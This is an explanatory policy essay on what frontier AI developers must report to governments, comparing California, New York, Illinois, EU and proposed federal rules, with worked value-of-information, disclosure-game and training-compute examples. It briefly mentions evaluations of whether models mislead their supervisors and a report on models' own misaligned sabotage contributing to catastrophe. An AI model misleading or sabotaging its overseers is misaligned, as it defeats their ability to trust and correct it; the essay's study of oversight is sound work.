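# Which information governments should demand from frontier AI developers

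## What governments now ask developers to report

Frontier AI reporting laws require developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to disclose information about those models to a government agency or to the public. The European Union has had such requirements since August 2025. California's law, the first in the United States, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would set a national rule.

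The American laws cover "frontier models", which they define as models trained using more than 10^26 computational operations. Few companies work at that scale. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for employees of such companies, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

### What the developer knows

A frontier model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the network, and a program adjusts the weights after each batch so that the network predicts the data slightly better. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. To make the model useful, the developer then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and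 the training program strengthens whatever earned a high score. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model, so nearly every law on the subject addresses protecting them.

Developers start testing a model before its training ends. Staff, and sometimes outside contractors, run evaluations that test things like whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it misleads the people supervising it. The results depend a good deal on how much effort testers put into drawing out the model's abilities, which is called elicitation. A model that fails a task when a tester simply asks may succeed with better tools, a hint about method and fifty attempts. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers made too little effort.

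Employees usually start using the model well before the public does. They have it write code and run experiments, often with access to the company's own systems. Release is the last step, when the developer makes the model available to customers and publishes a transparency report, which most companies call a system card or model card.

A developer holds the training logs, every test result, including those it left out of the system card, and a record of what the model did when staff gave it real work. A government official usually has only the system card and the access that any paying subscriber can get. The exceptions include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department. It has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier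 AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. These agreements have no statutory basis.

The gap is widest for internal use, as California's SB 53 illustrates. The copy archived in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer therefore never has to publish a transparency report on a model that only its employees use, however capable the model is and however long the company runs it. California's legislators saw this and separately required the largest developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developers choose.

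### Facts, promises and forecasts

It helps to sort what a developer can report by what it would take to show the developer wrong.

Some reports state verifiable facts about something that has happened or exists. For example, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month. An inspector with access to the company's computing logs could confirm or refute this in an afternoon. Other verifiable facts include the computing power used to train a model, a score on a named test and the theft of a set of weights. A verifiable report may still not have been checked.

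Promises are statements about how the developer will behave. In the same month, Lau and colleagues write, OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow development. Such a pledge can't be verified on the day it is made. It may be verifiable later if the wording is exact enough, but "slow" doesn't specify slower than what, or by how much. A safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk, is a collection of promises. California gives these promises some force, Kodama and Chen note, by fining large developers up to $1 million per violation if they break their own published frameworks. A vague framework is harder to break, so it carries less risk of a fine.

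A risk forecast is a developer's judgement of how likely or how severe future harm is. SB 53 calls for such judgements. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's 2025 *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* put the risk of the company's models' own misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe at very low, though not negligible. Outsiders can check the tests behind such a forecast and dispute its reasoning, but no record shows the true risk. If no catastrophe follows, that outcome would be almost as likely if the true risk were one in twenty as if it were one in a million.

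A large developer's transparency report under SB 53 must give the model's release date, the restrictions on its use and a summary of the company's catastrophic-risk assessments, but the format does not indicate that these deserve different amounts of trust. A single prohibition covers all false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exemption for statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption excuses honest mistakes about facts, but it nearly nullifies the prohibition for forecasts, since the state would have to show that the company disbelieved its own estimate or had no reasonable ground for it.

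### How the rules came about

The first American attempt was mainly a demand for facts. President Biden signed executive order 14110 on 30 October 2023 (Center for American Entrepreneurship, *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*). The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the federal government demand information from industry. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies with training runs above 10^26 operations report what they were training or planned to train, who owned the weights, how the weights were protected, and how the models had done in adversarial safety tests.

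In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation to make this reporting routine. Each quarter, companies would have had to tell the bureau whether they had carried out such a training run or planned one in the next six months, and whether they had a computing cluster above a set size. The bureau would then have sent them questions. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the proposal went no further.

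Biden's order is no longer in force, but state legislation still draws on its compute threshold. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's note on the newest state law, traces that law's threshold to it, and CSIS also trace the high thresholds in state bills generally to the order.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, one another and civil society. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a much more demanding bill that would have put duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, and required a means of shutting a model down. He then commissioned an expert study, published in June 2025 as the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. It found that developers disclosed too little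 in several areas, including how they acquire data, how they test models before release and what effects the models have afterwards, and it favoured third-party evaluation.

SB 53 followed in September 2025. Its preamble cites the report, but the law does not require third-party evaluation. According to CSIS, legislators added a duty to retain an outside evaluator in July and removed it before the final vote, and New York's legislators dropped a similar duty from their own bill after fierce opposition. Both states still require developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part. In CSIS's view, the bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what industry already did.

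SB 53's findings state that the major developers have already made published frameworks an industry practice. The only shortcoming they identify is that not all of these developers report consistently or sufficiently. A company can comply by including the required items in its ordinary system card. Rules built on existing practice require little extra work, and they stop a developer from quietly abandoning the practice when competition intensifies. But apart from the confidential reports on internal use and incidents, a diligent developer may tell the state little that it would not have published anyway.

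For most of this period, the federal government tried to stop states from regulating AI. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it, and that December Trump ordered a task force to challenge such laws in court. This began to change after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly explored government review of models before release, but its June order was voluntary and says companies may give federal officials early access to new models. Lau and colleagues report that leading AI executives signed a safety accord with the president in September, while binding bills stalled in Congress.

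### The five regimes

An amendment in March 2026 finalized New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Much of the act repeats California's SB 53. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same ten framework topics and the same transparency report, almost word for word, but a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while a California one describes how the developer "approaches" it. New York also requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them and charges them for the cost of running the scheme.

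Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The disclosure statement and whistleblower provisions begin in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

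Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three state laws are. Levi and colleagues call them an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine call them substantially harmonised and in effect a national standard, because developers will run the same models in all three states. The second description fits the content of the reports better. The laws differ mostly in who receives a report, how soon an incident report is due, and whether anyone audits.

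The EU's AI Act puts safety duties on developers of any model trained with at least 10^25 operations and deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and regulators can also designate smaller models. The Code of Practice spells out how developers can comply. Kodama and Chen explain that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, while Meta declined and must show compliance some other way. The EU rules also cover a broader range of risks than the American ones, including harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

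The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A month later, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member, was pressing for a September committee session on it and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, none of the eleven AI bills that committees had cleared over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

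The FRONTIER Act is the most developed American draft law. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes three tiers of developer, with yearly compliance audits for the upper two and continuous assessment of the top tier by government-licensed verification organisations. The Act would also override state laws on the same subjects.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
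|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for "large" ones | Developers of models from 10^25 operations deployed in the EU, plus designated smaller models | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties with higher revenue and AI spending |
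| **Who receives reports** | Office of Emergency Services; the public | New office in the Department of Financial Services; the public | Emergency management agency; Attorney General (incidents); the public | European AI Office | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; state attorneys general who opt in; the public |
| **Status, December 2026** | In force since 1 January 2026 | Enacted; in force 1 January 2027 | Enacted; in force 1 January 2027, some duties 2028 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement set to start August 2026 | Bill, not enacted |
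| **Training compute** | No | No | Not in the transparency report | Yes | No |
| **Evaluation results** | Yes, within risk-assessment summaries | Yes, within risk-assessment summaries | Yes, within risk-assessment summaries | Yes | Yes, within risk-assessment results |
| **Risk from internal use** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate periodic summary | Yes |
| **Serious incidents** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
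| **Safety framework** | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Yes | Yes |
| **Developer's own risk forecast** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Independent audit of compliance** | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | No, but outside evaluators test most new models | Yes |

A "yes" entry can reflect a weak requirement. The American entries for evaluation results are based on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which require only a summary of "the results" of risk assessments. Neither statute requires a developer to name the tests, give the scores or describe how it elicited the model's capabilities. A company could comply with a paragraph concluding that its model stayed below the company's own threshold, which is a prediction based on test results rather than the results themselves.

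The coverage rules also leave a gap. California and New York define large developers by their revenue in the previous calendar year. A young company that spends billions on training but has little revenue would owe California incident reports and a few release details, but no framework or risk assessment. The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also counts spending. Its middle tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI-related development spending over three years, and its top tier at $5 billion and $10 billion. These thresholds would cover most such companies, but not one with no revenue.

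Two of the three states chose disaster agencies to receive the reports, while New York chose a financial regulator, which has some experience supervising private firms and will have staff dedicated to this law. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send it, but SB 53 doesn't require it to review the internal-use summaries, so it may store those securely without reading them. The federal bill would require the Under Secretary to review both.

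The row for training compute is the oddest. Every American regime in the table uses compute to decide who is covered, but none of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the reporting section of the federal bill requires developers to report the figure. Each company calculates its own compute and decides whether the law applies. The EU's AI Act requires developers to include training compute in the technical documentation they keep ready for the AI Office, and to notify the European Commission if a model reaches the threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions each year, to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered. New York may have the quickest remedy, since the RAISE Act lets the new office consider further reporting requirements by regulation, and it could probably add training compute without another vote of the legislature.

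## Testing whether a report would change a decision

An official who has read a developer's report can do only a few things with it. She can decide whom the law covers, for instance by finding that a company's newest model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. She can have staff or an outside evaluator inspect the model, the training logs or the security around the weights. She can restrict the model by delaying its release or limiting who may use it. She can warn someone, such as another developer, a power company or the public. And she can change a rule, perhaps by moving a threshold or adding a reporting duty.

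Few officials hold all of these powers. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. California's SB 53 gives no state agency that power, and the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act will exist only if Congress passes it. The same test result may therefore matter much more to the Commission than to a California agency, unless the agency passes it to someone who can act. In their reporting proposal, Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs the legal authority to respond, as well as technical competence, independence and the ability to keep secrets. They add that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies may be better recipients for reports in their fields than one office that collects everything.

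### The value of a report

In decision theory, the value of information is the amount by which a person expects to do better by choosing after she sees the information instead of before. In terms of losses:

value of a report = (smallest expected loss without it) − (expected loss if the official reads it and then makes the best choice)

If an official would do the same thing whatever a report contained, the report is worth nothing to her, however accurate it is. But a report can be valuable even if it is unlikely to contain anything that would change her decisions, just as a smoke alarm can be worth buying even if it stays silent for twenty years.

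For example, suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and an official must either allow or restrict each model. Allowing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100 units. Restricting a safe one causes a loss of 20, because people lose a useful product. Correct choices cause no loss. Without a report, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 from allowing a model and 0.9 × 20 = 18 from restricting it, so she allows it. She would restrict it only if she thought the probability of danger, p, was above one in six (16.7%), where 100p = 20(1 − p).

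Now suppose she has a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. (Nobody knows the error rates of real AI evaluations this exactly.) Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe, so the test flags 80 dangerous models and 90 safe ones. Of the 170 flagged models, 80 (47%) are dangerous, so she restricts flagged models. Of the 830 models with a clean result, 20 (2.4%) are dangerous, so she allows those. Allowing the 20 dangerous models causes a loss of 2,000, and restricting the 90 safe ones causes a loss of 1,800, for an average of 3.8 per model. The test has cut her expected loss by 6.2 per model, so it is worth up to that much to her.

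Suppose the official has the developer's own statement instead of the test. The developer says "low risk" of 95% of dangerous models and 99% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 986 get that label, and 95 of those, or 9.6%, are dangerous. That is well under one in six, so the official allows all 986, as she would have without the statement. The statement changes her decision only for the other 14 models. Five of them (36%) are dangerous, so she restricts all 14. Her expected loss falls from 10 to 9.68, so the statement is worth 0.32, about a twentieth of the test's value.

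| What the official has | Dangerous models allowed, per 1,000 | Safe models restricted, per 1,000 | Expected loss per model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 100 | 0 | 10 | 90.0% |
| Developer's statement | 95 | 9 | 9.68 | 89.6% |
| Test | 20 | 90 | 3.8 | 89.0% |

The last column, the share of correct calls, is misleading because when danger is rare, that share mostly reflects how rare it is. A developer could truthfully defend its record by saying that its statements were right slightly more often than the test, but calling every model low risk would have been right even more often.

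The likelihood ratio is a better guide. It compares how often a given result occurs for dangerous models with how often it occurs for safe ones. Dangerous models get a clean test result 20% of the time and safe ones 90%, so a clean result divides the odds of danger by 4.5. The developer reports "low risk" for 95% of dangerous models and 99% of safe ones, so that report barely changes the odds. It declines to say "low risk" for only 5% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones, but such an admission multiplies the odds of danger by five, compared with eight for a failed test. An official with these numbers should take the developer's admissions seriously and largely ignore its reports of low risk.

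### Unearned authority in numbers

Now suppose the official misreads the developer's statement. Because "low risk" appears in the same document as the test results, and in the same sober prose, she gives it as much weight as a clean test. She then believes the chance of danger is 2.4% when it is really 9.6%. Her extra trust in the statement, beyond what the evidence for it supports, is unearned authority.

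If she can only allow or restrict the model, the mistake does no harm, because both figures are below 16.7% and she allows it either way. The mistake matters if she can also order an inspection that adds a loss of 3 and shows whether the model is dangerous. Allowing the model uninspected has an expected loss of 100 times the chance of danger, so inspecting is better whenever that chance is above 3%. She believes the chance is 2.4%, so she expects to lose only 2.4 without an inspection and skips it. Her true expected loss is 9.6, which the inspection would have reduced by 6.6.

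Misplaced trust leads to the wrong decision when the threshold for action lies between what the reader believes and what she should believe. Here, the 3% threshold lies between 2.4% and 9.6%.

She would have been better off if the developer had said nothing. With no statement, she would put the danger at 10%, inspect every model and lose 3 on each. Because she misread the statement, she inspects only the 14 models in 1,000 that lack the label and lets 95 dangerous ones through, for an average loss of 9.54. Someone who reads free information correctly can't expect to lose by receiving it, since she can always ignore it, but misreading it can lead to a large loss.

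The mistake can also make a useful test look pointless. Suppose she could order the imperfect test from the earlier example instead of the perfect inspection. Starting from 2.4%, even a flag would raise her estimate only to 16.5%, just short of the point where she would restrict, so she concludes that no result could change her decision. Starting from the true 9.6%, the test would cut her expected loss from 9.6 to 3.7.

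A label reading "developer's own estimate" may not prevent this. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on how sellers disclose quality, describes work by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore on advisers who admit to a conflict of interest. People don't discount the biased advice as much as they should, and advisers may feel freer to exaggerate after admitting the conflict.

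### Claims an outsider can check

Economists give two very different answers about how much an official should expect to learn from a developer that knows more than she does and wants her to make a particular decision. Which answer applies depends on whether she can check what the developer tells her.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller whose claims can be verified. For example, a seller might offer boxes that each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The buyer can count the apples after the sale, and the law forbids lying but not vagueness. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same logic, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty. The seller can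 foresee this, so she does best to write the true number. Economists call this process unravelling. The seller with the best product discloses its quality to stand apart from the rest, the seller with the next best product then has the same reason to disclose, and so on, until buyers can infer that a seller who stays silent has the worst product.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for what he called persuasion games, such as one between a regulated firm and its regulator. The firm may reveal, conceal or vaguely describe each piece of its data, but it may not misreport any. In equilibrium, the regulator assumes the worst that is consistent with what the firm has revealed, so the firm reveals everything that matters to her. Milgrom remarks that a buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard might infer that it doesn't exceed it by much. Similarly,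 if a developer writes in a transparency report only that its model stayed below the company's danger threshold, an official should assume that it stayed just below.

Unravelling depends on conditions that AI reporting often fails to meet. The theory implies that if those conditions held, a ban on lying and a suspicious reader would make reporting laws unnecessary.

The most awkward condition for a regulator is that she must be able to tell when a developer is holding something back. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". The apple seller knows what he packed, but a developer that publishes no result on biological weapons may have a bad result or may never have run the test. As long as the second explanation is plausible, the regulator can infer little from its silence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research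 agenda, lists ways a company could exploit this. It could run a dangerous-capability test with minimal effort, skip it, give outside testers a weaker version of the model, or leave key results out of its report. A rule can reduce the problem by naming tests that every developer must run and requiring a complete list of any other tests it ran, with their dates, which an inspector can compare with the computing logs.

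Readers also have limited attention. Milgrom analysed a case in which the buyer can absorb only a fixed number of facts, fewer than the seller has. In one equilibrium, the seller reports the most favourable ones. A careful buyer can still infer that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. But an official who reads thirty good results in a system card can use that inference only if she knows how many results the company had to choose from. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes AI suppliers as well placed for this kind of selection, since they can feature flattering benchmarks and under-report limitations and safety risks.

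Disclosure may also harm the developer, for example by revealing a trade secret. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) points out that such harm stops unravelling only if it outweighs what the sender gains by disclosing. A refusal to supply a bare test score, which gives away little, should therefore arouse suspicion, much more than a refusal to publish a detailed account of how the company trained its model, which gives away a lot. If developers can file such details in confidence, disclosure harms them less, and a refusal becomes more suspicious.

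The reader also has to be suspicious enough of what a report leaves out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple version of the game. The senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts when the audience is trusting. Many receivers were too trusting about what the senders withheld, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses. Regulators of frontier AI get very little feedback, because they see a few dozen models a year at most and the catastrophes they worry about have not happened.

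Companies may also withhold bad news that concerns their whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to disclose long-term harm, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others, because the comparison would have put customers off smoking. AI companies could be similarly reluctant to disclose a hazard that all their models share, and in that case a legal duty to report would bring out information that competition won't.

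Penalties can help restore candour. *Damages and Materiality* (2024), which models securities law, finds that as damages for withholding information rise, managers may switch from disclosing sparingly to disclosing every signal they receive. Such models typically assume that a court eventually sees what the managers hid. For this to hold in AI, developers have to keep their records, including those of tests whose results they disliked.

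### Claims nobody can check

In another of Grossman's examples, a doctor can document his medical school and his malpractice suits. But if he says he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, nobody can verify it, mainly because he hasn't explained what "best" means. A developer's claim that "our model poses low catastrophic risk" has the same problem. Economists call such statements cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener can't reliably verify.

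*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that an informed sender in this position will divide the possible facts into ranges and report only which range the truth is in. The closer the sender's interests are to the listener's, the more the sender can convey.

MIT lecture notes by Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 4*, contain a version that can be worked by hand. Suppose a model's safety is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The official wants to give the model a degree of freedom equal to its safety. The developer wants a small amount b more than that, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the freedom granted and its ideal. With b = 0.1, Wolitzky's formula allows at most two grades, one for safety below 0.3 and one for safety above it. The official grants 0.15 for the lower grade and 0.65 for the upper, the middle of each range.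 A developer whose model is at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the grades. Developers with safer models prefer the upper grade and those with less safe models prefer the lower, so they report their grades truthfully.

A third grade would not work, because developers near a boundary would claim the better grade and the official would learn to discount it. Once b reaches 0.25, even two grades fail, and the official learns nothing from what the developer says. So a regulator who distrusts a vague forecast gains nothing by demanding the same forecast to two decimal places, because the vagueness comes from the conflict of interest, which a finer scale doesn't change.

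The earlier example gives a rough sense of how far a real developer's interests conflict with an official's. Suppose the company loses the full 20 when an official restricts a safe model, but would bear only a tenth of the 100 lost in a disaster. It would then prefer to go ahead until the chance of danger reached two in three, while the official would want to stop at one in six. If the chance is between those figures, the company gains by saying "low risk". If it wanted approval whatever the facts, it would say this equally often of safe and dangerous models, and its statement would be worth nothing to the official. The gap between 95% and 99% in the example represents whatever shared interest or fear of exposure remains. Developers have some of both. A catastrophe would probably ruin the company that caused it, and many of its staff would dread one for other reasons.

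Talk can be more informative than this suggests. Wolitzky covers models in which lying hurts the sender, and others in which two informed senders report separately and the listener punishes both if they disagree, which is one argument for having an outside evaluator file its own report. In another of his examples, a seller with two products tells the buyer which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and the buyer can believe it because the seller earns the same from either product. By analogy, asking a developer which of its model's hazards worries it most may reveal more than asking whether the model is dangerous. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, since even a slight preference for selling one product could determine which one the seller recommends. If a biology inspection would disrupt the company more than a cybersecurity inspection, an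 official should expect the developer to name cybersecurity as its main worry.

Most reporting items fall somewhere between claims that can be fully checked and claims that can't be checked at all. *Verification Required* (2026), a study of persuasion by AI systems, notes that in practice checking takes resources and many attributes remain unverifiable, so theories that assume either extreme don't fully describe the world. People drafting a rule have some choice over which kind of claim the developer makes, because it often depends on the rule's wording. For example, "Give the score on this named test, the number of attempts and the tools allowed" asks for an answer that is easier to check than "Describe the risk of cyber misuse", which invites claims that can't be checked.

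### Four tests for a reporting item

A reporting item is worth including in a law if it informs a decision, someone can check it, developers' answers are comparable, and its cost is acceptable.

The drafter can apply the first test by completing the sentence "If the report shows X, our office will do Y." *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting on AI evaluations, has a similar field where evaluators name the concrete decisions their results inform and the outcomes that would trigger an action, such as holding back a release. The decision can also be the developer's. Kolt and colleagues want reporting to improve developers' conduct as well, and a company that has to measure something may act on what it finds before any official does. Because this benefit is easy to claim for any item, the drafter should still be able to say what the company would do differently.

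To check a claim, the drafter needs to know which record would show it to be false, who may see that record and how long the developer must keep it. The check can happen after the report is filed and cover only a sample of reports. In Grossman's example, a diamond seller is honest about a stone's weight because the buyer can have it weighed after the sale and return it. Sampling only works if penalties are large enough. Under California's $1 million cap on fines, if inspectors audited one report in ten and caught every lie in the reports they audited, the expected fine for a lie would be at most $100,000, which is trivial for a large developer. Most of the deterrence would have to come from damage to the developer's reputation.

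An official with one inspection team and five developers needs comparable answers to decide where to send the team. Dranove and Jin list standardised, easily comparable results among the features that distinguish disclosure from other ways of assuring quality, such as brands and warranties. When every developer must answer the same question in the same units, a missing answer stands out, and the unravelling argument begins to apply again. But firms improve whatever the form measures and may neglect the rest. Dranove and Jin note that hospital report cards may encourage hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. Regulators can limit this by changing some of the required tests from year to year.

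Information is worth demanding only if its value exceeds its cost. If the test in the worked example cost 7 per model, the official should do without it, because it saves her only 6.2. Staff time is the obvious cost, but probably not the largest. Each extra item also leaves the official less attention for the others, and some items would do harm if they leaked.

A duty to report can leave everyone knowing less. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, agree that mandatory disclosure is better for information firms already have, but in their model firms investigate their products more when they may withhold bad results. A drug company that must publish every finding on side effects may commission fewer studies, and a developer that must report every dangerous-capability result may stop looking for dangerous capabilities. Regulators can avoid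 most of this problem by requiring the test as well as its result, but only for tests they know enough to specify.

### Reporting in order to explore

Sometimes the regulator doesn't know enough to tell which information would change a decision. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warns that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and supports disclosure partly because it helps regulators find the right targets and tools. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles and close oversight and moving towards specific rules later, since the risks are poorly understood and regulators have limited expertise and access to information. Kolt and colleagues point out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not deal with general-purpose models at all. A regulator in 2021 who demanded only the information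 she needed for her existing decisions would have had no reason to ask about these models.

This is a good objection to a narrow reading of the first test, but the idea behind the test still holds, because changing a rule is itself a decision, and a report that will probably reveal nothing can still be worth having. If an item has a 2% chance of exposing a hazard that nobody had thought of, and early action would avert a loss of 500 units, the item has an expected value of 10 units. But anyone can make up numbers like these for any item, and a regulator who accepts them all will end up with more material than her staff can read.

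For exploratory items, governments should request raw material, such as full test results and logs, because a company's summary leaves out whatever its writers thought unimportant, and a later question may depend on it. Often the developer can keep the material and produce it on request, which takes little effort and lets the government examine it later. Checking matters as much for these items as for any others, except for open questions, such as what the model did this quarter that its developers did not expect. These are worth asking even though no inspector can prove that the answer is complete. A substantive answer is an admission and a good reason to inspect, although a blank one is almost no evidence that nothing unexpected happened.

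Exploratory items should have an expiry date. If an item has prompted no inspection, warning or rule change after two or three years, the regulator should have to justify it again or drop it.

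## Asking for compute and training-run facts

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, used to train a model. American laws rely on this figure but don't require developers to report it. A developer can work it out from the size of the model or from the hardware used to train it.

### Two ways to count

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through the model's parameters, which is another name for its weights. For every parameter, the chips do about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. So:

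training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4×10^11) × (4×10^13) = 9.6×10^25 operations, just under the American threshold of 10^26. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the formula.

The hardware count is:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

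Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose the developer ran 30,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation for 8 million seconds, or about three months. That gives 30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,000,000 = 9.6×10^25 operations again.

### What moves a run across the line

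This developer is only 4×10^24 operations short of the threshold, so its choice of what to count could determine whether it crosses. The first and traditionally largest stage of training is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of the total computing, according to the research group Epoch AI, and a regulator could ignore the rest. Developers now put much more computing into later stages and into preparing data, and the rules often leave that work out.

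California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. In reinforcement learning, the model first writes attempts at a task and then trains on them. Suppose the attempts come to 1.4 trillion tokens. Training on them takes 3.4×10^24 operations, which brings the model's total to 9.94×10^25, just under the 10^26 threshold. Writing them takes another 1.1×10^24, which raises the total to 1.005×10^26. The statute most naturally covers both steps, but a developer could argue that only the training counts.

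Synthetic data, which is text one model generates to train another, raises a similar problem. If an older model of the same size generated a quarter of the 40 trillion tokens, it used about 8×10^24 operations, and adding those alone would put the new model over the threshold. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation as part of training compute, but SB 53 doesn't list it.

Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability with far less computing. Suppose the teacher took 5×10^26 operations to train and the student 3×10^25. If the company keeps the teacher for its own staff and releases only the student, on a plain reading of SB 53 it does not have to publish a transparency report on either.

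Two companies can also produce a frontier model between them without either counting as a frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and another adds 2×10^25 of its own training. The total of 1.1×10^26 operations makes it a frontier model. But under the definitions that the California Department of Technology reproduces, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing to pass the threshold, and neither company did.

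A single total hides all of these choices. A rule should require developers to report separate figures for pre-training, reinforcement learning (both parts), synthetic data, any teacher model and any training that another company did first. The agency can then add them up however it likes and change its definition later without asking again.

### Checking the figure

In the example, 30,000 chips running for 8 million seconds come to 67 million chip-hours. At a cloud price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $133 million. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, drew 1.4 kilowatts, the site would need 42 megawatts and use about 93 gigawatt-hours over the run. The price and wattage are assumptions, but an inspector can get the real figures from invoices, purchase records and the electricity supplier.

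These records set an upper limit on the compute the company could have used for training. At 100% utilisation, the same chips could have done 2.4×10^26 operations, and at 42% they would have crossed the American threshold of 10^26. An inspector can't use electricity readings to distinguish 40% utilisation from 42%, or training from serving customers. But if the company had rented only a tenth as many chips, the upper limit would be 2.4×10^25, and the inspector wouldn't need to check further.

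For a developer near the threshold, the inspector needs the training logs, which record how many tokens the model processed. She can put the model's size and token count into the first formula and divide the result by the amount of computation the chips could have done at full speed. A result near 40% is plausible. If she gets 10%, the chips were mostly idle or busy with something else, perhaps a second training run or a stage that the developer left out. She should ask the developer which it was.

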